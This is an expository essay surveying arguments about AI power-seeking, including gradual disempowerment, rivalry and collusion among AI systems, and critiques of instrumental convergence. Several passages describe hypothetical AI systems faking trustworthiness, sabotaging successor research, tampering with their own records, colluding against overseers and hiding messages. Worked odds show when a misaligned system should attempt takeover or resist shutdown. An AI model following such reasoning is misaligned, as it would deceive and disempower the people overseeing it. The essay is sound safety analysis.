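Governments already use this kind of power against each other. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit networks that businesses built for other reasons. Networks that carry money and information tend to develop hubs, because new users join where most other users already are. Once a hub is established, users have little reason to leave unless many others leave at the same time. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which a few guards could observe everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

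Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it was carrying more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions, and nearly every major bank depended on it.

In 2012 the European Union, under pressure from the United States, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a top priority in talks over the country's nuclear programme, and this became a key part of the eventual deal. Iran was under other sanctions too, so we can't tell how much the ban achieved by itself. But it gave Western governments something to bargain with, without having to persuade Iran's leaders or fight them.

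SWIFT's managers ran the network, but they had little choice about how governments used it. They refused requests for data through much of the 1990s, then gave way to American subpoenas after the attacks of September 2001. The United States also had legal authority over many of the internet's hubs, and it used them for surveillance. It largely refrained from cutting other countries off, because it wanted an open internet and had few legal means of making technology companies cut them off. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs suitable laws and institutions, as well as a hub within its reach, to weaponize interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, to cover any actor that gains a bargaining advantage from its position in a network. Under that definition, an AI company could weaponize interdependence, and perhaps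 an AI system could too.

Using a chokepoint gives people a reason to find a way around it. Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. When the United States threatened to cut Iran off from SWIFT again in 2018, European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channels. Similarly, an AI system that blacked out one city for an afternoon would give every other city a reason to retrain its engineers. An AI that wanted lasting power would do better to run the grid well until people could no longer run it themselves.

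### Systems that make themselves useful

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes AI systems gaining control of society in roughly this way. His story has two parts, and the first doesn't require any system to seek power. He argues that machine learning works best on goals that we can measure quickly, so it will help much more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime, and more with persuading voters than with helping them judge what is true. People can correct these measures for a while, but eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to understand what has gone wrong. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they influence the world. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

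In the second part, some systems do seek influence. Developers train a large number of systems and keep those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well so that people would use it. Developers could test for trustworthiness, but such a system would try to look trustworthy. At first it would earn money for its owners and give sensible advice, because a system caught misbehaving could expect to be shut down. Eventually society might depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The systems would then have much less to lose by misbehaving.

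Christiano expects control to break down during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. Any attempt by the leaders to respond might fail in the same way, because it would rely on other automated systems.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to prevent one. Wei Dai replied that they might still expect to gain more by causing one, especially if they thought people were about to take their influence back. Ngo's objection is much weaker once the systems are self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, since they could survive a collapse.

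Carl Shulman complained instead that the post gave readers the impression that no robot armies would be involved. He thought AI systems would end up controlling the means of force, so even a united humanity couldn't fight back. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second story. But he expected people to lose control before such armies could beat a united humanity, because people wouldn't be united and there would be easier ways for things to fail. He also thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

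### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work. They consider the second reason more important and easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. In Emerson's terms, people have power over these institutions because the institutions depend on them, and people will lose that power as AI takes over the work.

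In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Strikes will also lose their force. As wages shrink, consumers will have a smaller share of the money, and firms will increasingly produce what other firms and AI systems buy.

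People could become richer and still lose economic influence. Suppose they earn 70 of an economy's total income of 100, and the economy then grows to 1,000 while their income doubles to 140. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but their share of income has fallen from 70% to 14%. If the price of land has risen tenfold, they can afford only a fifth as much of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. They warn that it could become absolute if people could no longer afford scarce necessities such as land and energy.

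In its argument about culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* treats beliefs and customs as competing to spread. So far they have needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep a harmful belief going even if its followers did badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this one of the paper's best points.

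Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in 2023, when it became moody and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the data that companies use to train later models. Other companies' models now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread from one AI system to others. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating and wrote about it, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without human interest.

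States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rulers who don't need taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to them, and can use the AI profits to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Russell's technical oligarchs needed people to run the power stations, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

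The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a state's existing institutions matter as well as the source of its money. But people still ran Norway's ministries and police, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose those roles too.

### Checks and objections

These institutions might correct each other. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would protect incomes by making people more dependent on the state. A state that paid its citizens and didn't need their taxes would have leverage over them. Companies could also use their growing profits to lobby against protection for workers, as tobacco companies lobbied for decades against the public interest. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so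 institutions can correct a problem after long resistance. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to assume that people would lose their influence faster than they could organise to protect it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters because, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If progress stopped permanently during the rise, workers could be better paid and still needed. A temporary halt would postpone the collapse and give people time to prepare.

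It is also unclear whether people need to be useful to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Their votes matter because officials carry out the result of an election and soldiers don't overturn it. If machines replaced the officials and soldiers, the effect of a vote would depend on whose instructions the machines followed.

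Some people accept the forecast but don't think the outcome would be so bad. One reader of the paper's announcement suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could end in human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and would no longer be able to secure it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if every AI system does what its developer and user want, and doubts that people would survive it for long.

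Kulveit and colleagues support their case with history and economic reasoning, but have no experiment that shows the whole process. They published a version, *Position* (2025), at a machine learning conference with a separate category for position papers.

### The system and its owner

Oil gives rulers power but has none itself, and the same would be true of an AI system that always did what its owner wanted. If a city depended on the system for electricity, the owner, not the system, would have leverage over the city. The system itself would have leverage only if it had its own goals, it could withhold its work, and its owner could not replace it quickly.

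The grid example therefore needs two replacement times, one for the city to find another supplier and one for the supplier to replace its AI system.

| | Supplier can replace the system in two hours | Supplier needs six months |
|---|---|---|
| City can change supplier in two hours | Nobody has much leverage | The system has leverage over the supplier |
| City needs six months | The supplier has leverage over the city | The system has leverage over the supplier and, through it, the city |

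The bottom row matters most for the argument about misaligned AI. A supplier that wants to keep its customers has a reason to make switching difficult. It may only intend to charge high prices, but if its own engineers then forget how to run the grid, its AI system will have the leverage that the supplier built up for itself. A system could also take control of a grid by hacking into it, and the supplier might not know that it had lost control.

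Governments can also control infrastructure they don't own. SWIFT was owned by the banks that used it, but American and European authorities could decide whom it served. They could probably do the same with an AI company, as long as the company could still make its systems obey. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would keep that ability, because AI systems might do too much work, too quickly, for people to check. They also suggest that some systems might effectively own themselves. They say the debate has mostly been about AI concentrating power among a few people, and has paid less attention to people handing power over to AI systems.

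Leverage also requires the system to want something from people. If it wanted nothing, their dependence would only make them easier to remove.

### Measuring how much firms depend on AI

If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, more and more firms will use AI. We could check this by counting those firms, but the count wouldn't measure how much they depend on AI.

A shop that uses AI to write advertisements could stop using it tomorrow, but a hospital that uses AI to schedule every operation would first have to find staff who could still draw up the schedule by hand.

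Counting users also doesn't separate dependence on AI in general from dependence on one system or company. If several companies sell similar models, a firm that can't work without AI may still be able to change supplier in a day. Farrell and Newman make a similar exception for goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network, since these don't develop hubs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. Emerson's rule suggests also measuring how long each firm would take to do the work without its AI system and what it would lose in the meantime. A firm could test this by switching the system off for a day, but the result would be misleading if the employees who used to do the work were still there.

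## The view that other AI systems are the main rivals

Other AI systems threaten an AI system's leverage over a firm, because the firm may be able to switch to one of them. An AI that seeks power more generally may face the same threat. It could outpace humans, who need days to arrange a meeting and decades to raise and train new people. Another AI system would think as fast, copy itself as easily, and perhaps want the same chips and electricity.

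People would probably be the greater danger to a misaligned AI system at first, since they could switch it off. That danger would shrink as machines took over people's work, while the danger from other AI systems would grow. If power is the excess of one side's strength over another's, as Hobbes thought, a system far stronger than people would still have no power over an equally strong rival.

### Rivals from other developers

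In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether the first project to build a superintelligence might end up with no rivals. He called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A project that had one could stop everyone else from catching up and become a singleton. He thought this more likely if progress was fast. If AI abilities doubled every month, a developer one month ahead of its nearest competitor would have systems twice as capable. If they doubled every year, its systems would be only about 6% more capable.

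A system that expects the winner to shut out everyone else may have to act before it is ready. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking control today and would have a 40% chance after a year of preparation. If a stronger rival has a 5% chance each month of taking control first, the system has a 54% chance of getting through the year, so waiting gives it about a 22% chance overall and is the better choice. If the rival's chance is 20% a month, the system has only a 7% chance of getting through the year. Waiting then gives it less than a 3% chance overall, so it does better to act today, even though its own strength is growing.

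People might benefit if rivalry led AI systems to try to seize power too early, because a premature attempt is more likely to fail and would alert people to the danger. But if five systems each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 41%. People would have to learn enough from the first failure to stop the others.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a story of this kind. Three American companies are within a month of each other in the race to build advanced AI. The leading company's misaligned system, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with a misaligned Chinese system. After the American government shuts it down, Agent-4 offers itself to other governments and gains control of some of their weapons.

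The two allies estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. But the United States has far more computers, and they expect its system, Elara-3, to surpass them, so they try to provoke a war. They are more willing than people to gamble, partly because they think merely surviving would leave them irrelevant. When the United States responds with restraint, they settle for a secret deal that gives them three quarters of outer space.

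The AI Futures Project concedes that a world war was also a plausible ending and that it chose the deal largely because a deal was easier to model. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, found its events a bit too fast and too optimistic. The story is useful mainly as a worked example of how fear of a rival could lead a system to take a bad gamble.

### Copies and successors

Whether copies of a system are its allies or its rivals depends on its goals. Two copies of a paperclip maximizer have the same goal, and it makes no difference to that goal which of them makes the paperclips. If a system's goal is to keep itself running, though, two copies are rivals whenever there is only enough electricity for one. Copies that start with the same goals may also end up with different ones if their owners train them for different jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that natural selection among AI systems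 may favour selfish traits. A system that got more chips for its own copies would become more common, whatever its developers had intended.

A successor could be a more dangerous rival than a copy or a competitor's system, because its makers intend it to be more capable. The present system may not know how to make the successor share its goals, just as people don't know how to reliably make AI systems share theirs. Bostrom counted self-improvement among his six superpowers, but an AI that improves itself by building a new system with different goals may only create a rival that can defeat it.

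Suppose a system has a 10% chance of gaining control by itself, while its successor would have a 60% chance. If the system cares only about which goals win, it should help build the successor only if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the successor shares its goals. Below that, the system would do better to delay the research.

People who wanted slower progress might then have an AI system as an ally, though perhaps not an open one. A system that refused to work on its successor would reveal that it had goals to protect, and another developer might build a stronger system anyway. It might instead deliberately do the research badly, or try to take control before its makers replaced it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 tries to steer its company's research so that the next model will share its goals. A system whose goals concerned only its current task would have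 no reason to do any of this.

The same problem returns at the end of the story, when the three AI systems design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce their deal on everyone, including themselves. They are fairly sure, but "not entirely confident", that they have given it the right goals. Once it is running on most of the world's AI chips, they can do little more, though in the story it keeps the deal.

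### People as bystanders

AI systems that compete with one another could destroy people without treating them as opponents. In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), humanity dies out although no single person or system causes it. "Multipolar" means that no one AI or group dominates the world. Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks such disasters could come from processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. He compares them to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times and someone may wander off, but that person will hurry to catch up and the group will still get there.

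In his main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms in fields such as construction, materials and utilities trade increasingly with one another, until together they no longer need outside firms. They sell people cheap goods and give their former workers generous retirement packages, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop. Industry then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

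Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate in time to keep up. The ending doesn't change, because the pressure to produce faster is the same in each version.

The rivalry is more explicit in a faster version, in which three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more every day until it runs out of resources. To avoid a conflict, the organisations divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each then expands and fortifies its own sector as quickly as it can, in case the others attack. They build these defences against each other, but people can't get past them either. Competing for power over other agents leads the organisations to increase their power over nature. Critch thinks self-copying factories are more likely when several organisations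 compete than when one is in charge, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

In another of his stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't prevent the war, because they receive a false warning and follow their instructions.

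Someone might object that competition alone doesn't explain why the firms in the main story turn against human interests. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could automate just as thoroughly, compete just as hard, and spend the profits on keeping its shareholders alive. This is a good objection, but it assumes that the AI systems share their owners' goals and that the owners care about everyone else. It also doesn't address the accidental war. Critch recommends giving every system a strong aversion to human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure, and says that both are arguably necessary.

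### Obedient systems that fail to cooperate

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), give a mathematical reason to doubt that AI systems' obedience would be enough to prevent bad outcomes. In a delegation game, each person hands a decision to an AI system, and the systems deal with one another. There is a control problem if a system fails to do what its user wants. Even if every system does exactly what its user wants, the result may still be bad for everyone because the systems fail to cooperate.

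In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn, for a payoff of 6, or a road along the beach, for a payoff of 2. If both take the autobahn, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3, and if both take the beach road, it lowers each car's payoff by 2. The table gives the first car's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
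| First car takes the autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes the beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the passengers want exactly what the cars want. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. They could do this fairly by taking turns on the autobahn.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose two companies each tell an AI system to secure as much of a shared water supply as possible. If both systems hold back, each company gets a payoff of 100. If only one grabs the water, its company gets 101 and the other gets 0. If both grab it, they ruin the supply and each company gets 1. Both systems will grab the water, because that is better for their own company whatever the other does. Sourbut and colleagues proved that people can lose almost everything at stake in such a game, even when each system is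 perfectly obedient and makes no mistakes, and the game has only one equilibrium.

They also derived a limit on how much people can lose:

loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − C) × (w⋆ − w₀)] + R

The loss is the difference between the best average result people could have had and the one they get. M grows as the systems' goals move further from their users' goals. The systems' best possible average payoff is w⋆, their worst average at a Nash equilibrium is w₀, and w_ε is the worst average they might get when they also make mistakes. C measures how well the systems overcome their conflicting incentives, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor r converts the systems' payoffs into people's, and R corrects for cases where this rate differs between users.

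For the two cars, M and R are 0, r is 1, w⋆ is 4, and both w₀ and w_ε are 3, so the loss is at most 1 − C. Passengers lose an average of 1 each if the cars can't cooperate at all, and nothing if the cars cooperate perfectly.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten possible outcomes each. People did better when the systems were more capable or more cooperative, and when the systems' goals were closer to their users' goals or to one another's. Similar goals mattered more than ability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games. Their model gives each person one system and lets only the systems act, so it can't represent people who notice a problem and intervene.

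The ability that C measures is good for people only if the systems want what their users want. Otherwise, systems that cooperate better will get more of what they themselves want, which could include getting rid of their users.

### Why AI systems might side with one another

Some people hope to use rivalry between AI systems to keep them all under control. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) describes the forecast in the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AI systems will provide checks and balances like those in the American constitution. A developer could ask one system to inspect another's work and reward it for reporting sabotage. Two misaligned systems would probably have different goals, so neither would have an obvious reason to protect the other.

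Collusion, in which AI systems act together against the wishes of the people responsible for them, could defeat this plan. If people can switch off two systems with unrelated goals, both systems can gain by working together, so they aren't in a constant-sum game. Suppose each values control of the world at 100 and gets nothing if it is switched off. If they removed people and tossed a coin for control, each could expect 50. If people would reward an informer with a supervised existence that it values at 5, each system would do better to join the plot if the plot had more than a one in ten chance of success.

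This doesn't explain why the two systems would ally with each other. One could instead join people against the other and share the gains with them. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that superintelligences could work out from each other's code whether they would keep a promise, but people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out. Superintelligences could also exchange far more offers in an hour than people could read, and perhaps hide messages in ordinary text.

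In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally don't trust each other, and each would betray the other if it could win alone. They combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation, and the alliance lasts because neither can manage without the other. The national leaders who later accept Consensus-1 are in a much weaker position, since they can't check its goals and think they are signing a narrower treaty.

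Yudkowsky's argument requires AI systems to be very good at checking each other's goals, which people find extremely hard to do. A modern AI system consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and another AI system might be no better than people at finding a hidden intention in them. It would also need to know that its partner hadn't stored a different version of itself elsewhere, ready to break the deal later. If AI systems did learn to check each other's goals, one that sympathised with people could teach them the method, though people might not know whether to believe it.

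### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people could easily prevent collusion among AI systems that only answer questions. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asked what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence. He thinks many researchers wrongly equate AI safety with control of a single system.

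His answer depends on using many systems that differ in training, knowledge and tasks. Suppose people ask twenty systems to look for a hidden flaw in the design of a power station. A plot to conceal the flaw can succeed only if all twenty keep quiet. If each has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all join is about 12%. If they are identical copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 90%.

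Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so the possibility that identical copies would collude doesn't refute this. Yudkowsky raises the more serious objection that if twenty very intelligent systems could all see that they would do better by cooperating, their decisions wouldn't be independent, however differently people had trained them.

Systems from different companies may also be less varied than they look, because developers use similar methods and much of the same text. The Gradient Institute warns that when similar systems share a weakness, they can all fail at once in a way that looks just like genuine agreement. Twenty confident reports that the power station was safe might then be no better evidence than one.

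People must also be able to tell which system is honest. In the AI Futures Project's story, American officials order Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president still orders Agent-4's shutdown, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. A system that informs on another is much more useful if people can check its claims. People can check a report of a crack in a pipe, but they may not be able to check a claim about another system's intentions.

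Drexler's argument is most convincing when people choose the AI systems, decide what each one knows and keep them from talking freely to each other. It is much weaker once the systems run companies or have escaped from their developers. The firms in Critch's stories survive by trading with each other, so nobody could isolate them without closing down the economy they run.

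## The view that wanting power does not mean wanting power over people

An AI system has a reason to fight people, or to join other systems against them, only if it wants something they could keep from it. Carlsmith and others expect that it would, because power is useful for almost any goal. Several philosophers reply that this argument uses "power" in two senses. Nearly every agent has a reason to want power in the sense of being well placed to get what it wants. But humanity is in danger only if an AI system has power in the sense of controlling people or the resources they live on, and an agent could want the first kind of power without the second.

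Suppose an AI system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It needs computers, electricity and time, but it has no obvious use for people's obedience.

### Three kinds of power

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three kinds of power. One is resource control power, the ability to allocate, withhold and direct resources that matter to humanity. They count other agents' decisions and movements among these resources, so it covers both power over nature and power over agents. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. Controlling one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, even if it were useful for some purpose, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on that moon.

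Goal-robust power is the ability to reach a particular goal whatever happens. Two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, she can still catch her flight, so she has more of this power. Similarly, a chess player tries to control the centre of the board long before he knows which moves will win the game.

Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measure as POWER. This kind of power depends on what an observer knows. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can still guess that it will acquire things that are useful for most purposes. But the agent knows what it wants, and it has no reason to care how well it would do at goals it doesn't have.

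Being president gives someone huge control over resources, but it gets in the way of anyone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. Ruling people takes up much more of a person's life than having money does. Levinstein and Rushing think most people would take an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way not to become president.

They expect an AI system with a distant goal to seek goal robust power, because its plans have to work even when unexpected things happen. The kind of power it would seek depends on its goal and its abilities. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could become famous first, pay people to follow her, get good at writing cruel jokes, or take over the world and order everyone to follow her. All four would work, and we can't tell which she would choose without knowing a lot about her. Similarly, an AI system that wanted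 to calculate π might seize the chip factories, but it might do better to ensure that a healthy economy kept producing and improving chips.

Levinstein and Rushing conclude in favor of what they call power-seeking agnosticism, the view that until we know an AI system's goal and how it could reliably achieve it, we should be agnostic about whether it would seek power in a way that threatens humanity. This isn't much comfort, since they estimate the danger at 25% and think it would be unreasonable to be nearly certain either way.

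The argument for this view is weaker against the possibility that people will switch the system off, because a robust plan has to allow for them. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) builds on this point, treating people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. It concedes that the size of the effect is an open question.

An AI system could stop people from interfering without ruling them, for example by hiding a spare copy of itself. Similarly, a landowner who puts a strong lock on her sluice gate stops the town from opening it without governing the town. But the townspeople can learn to pick locks, and if she has to keep ahead of everything they might try, she may end up wanting to control what they learn and whom they meet. Levinstein and Rushing accept that a system might turn to aggressive measures if it saw people, or another AI system they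 might build, as a real threat to its survival. Whether a system would seek power over people therefore depends largely on whether a modest defence would be enough.

### An agent with random desires

The π calculator is only one example, and the philosophers may have picked a harmless one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tries to avoid this problem by choosing desires at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, randomly scores how much she would like each way the world could turn out, and asks which choices those desires would make rational.

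If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her more resources, because she may dislike what she would have to do to get them. An AI that calculates π, for example, might not want to stop calculating in order to seize power. Gallow thinks formal work like that of Turner and colleagues leaves out such preferences.

Some people reply that power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer seems right when the downside is something the agent dislikes, but less convincing when it is lost time. An agent that can run a thousand copies of itself can govern without stopping its calculations, although it has to use some of its computers for governing.

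Gallow still finds three biases. One is that Sia is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. She keeps her present desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep them two times in three.

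She is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. If someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and she can take only one, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. She is also somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example of this last bias, her chances of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

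Gallow points out that Sia might have fewer choices if she got rid of people, even though they might otherwise stop her, because other agents keep presenting her with decisions. Once the landowner has removed the town, nobody will ask her to sell water, sign an agreement or settle a dispute. Removing people may also leave a great deal to chance, since the result depends on how they respond. This second point fits what makes agents harder to control than things. The first is less persuasive, because most agents would rather not face some of these choices, such as how to answer a lawsuit.

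Preferring to have choices also doesn't imply preferring to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most nine rounds, she has ten possible plans, from never playing to playing all nine. Only one plan avoids the gun, so if she were equally likely to adopt any of the ten, she would have a 90% chance of playing at least once.

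Gallow also distinguishes being more likely to do something from being likely to do it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. So even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination might still be very unlikely.

We can't use his method to work out how unlikely Sia is to disempower humanity, because the answer depends on how we count her options, and nobody knows how to do that for the real world. He proves that with n options, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. If she has three options and one is to disempower humanity, the chance she chooses it is at least 25%. If she has twenty, the minimum is about one in 500,000.

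### When power would tempt almost anyone

Tarsney defends a limited version of the original claim. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can give outcomes a wider range of probabilities. Gaining abilities without losing any can't make a rational agent worse off, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the position with strictly more abilities. But most real choices give an agent some abilities and take away others.

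Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The better position depends on what the agent wants:

| | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome except one | Certain to be happy | Happy 5/6 of the time |
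| Happy with only one outcome | Happy 1/3 of the time | Happy 1/2 of the time |

An agent that is easy to please mostly wants to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please wants to bring about the rare outcome it likes. If we don't know which sort of agent we have, we can't say which position it would consider more powerful.

The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no position is better than that, and coming very close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be little help in predicting how AI systems will behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get anything like absolute power, and where seeking power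 is risky and rules out a quiet life.

Even then, whether the agent should try to take over depends on what it expects if it does nothing. Suppose it values total control at 100, expects 60 if it does nothing, and gets 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it expected only 5 from doing nothing, a 6% chance would be enough. So a system that people were about to shut down or retrain might attempt a takeover that a system with better prospects would not. Tarsney acknowledges that an AI system could also have a strong aversion to seeking power.

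He leaves open how far an agent that seeks power would want to take it away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each too polite to object to anyone's choice of toppings. Each of them can get any pizza just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. They can't all have this power if they want different things and won't defer to each other. One friend can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. People would be much less willing to defer to an AI system whose plans for the world differed much from theirs.

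### Robbing banks and ruling the world

David Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to a different step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people often treat as one:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents reach their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
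- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue some money, since he hopes to be paid every month. But hardly anyone tries to control the whole world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

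*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories of AI takeover tend to imagine an agent with one overriding goal, whereas language models get a variety of values from the human writing in their training data. But that writing includes the thoughts of conquerors and swindlers, so having varied values doesn't necessarily make a model safe.

The bank example works because Thorstad has good values, and the worry about misaligned AI is that it won't have them. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't conquer the world to make them drink more. To expect a catastrophe, we would need a reason to think that AI systems will care far too little about whether they disempower people, or will value something so much that it outweighs everything else they care about.

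Designers have often given simple systems the wrong goal. Thorstad mentions one that learned to put a bucket over its head because its designers had rewarded it for seeing few dry tomato plants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that capable systems won't misread instructions so crudely.

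That is fair evidence that the model understood the moral problem. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the chance, and Thorstad observes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he treats understanding morality and being motivated by it as separate matters.

### A conjecture about other agents

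Turner and colleagues conjectured, from their results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. According to Thorstad, they offered no extended argument for this. He also argues that shutdown avoidance is the wrong thing to prove, because it implies that a system already trying to disempower humanity would resist being stopped, but doesn't explain why it would try to disempower humanity.

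The criticism is fair, since a model with only one agent can't show what happens to other agents. Harris and Suo's maze simulation later gave the conjecture a little support, but the simulated human never learned to resist.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much by counting reward functions. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large group of states in which an agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but never leave them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a Dreamland of 99 states has a POWER of 0.99, compared with 1/2 for a single shutdown state. By the reasoning used to predict that agents will avoid shutdown, most agents should also prefer Dreamland to a small room with real things in it.

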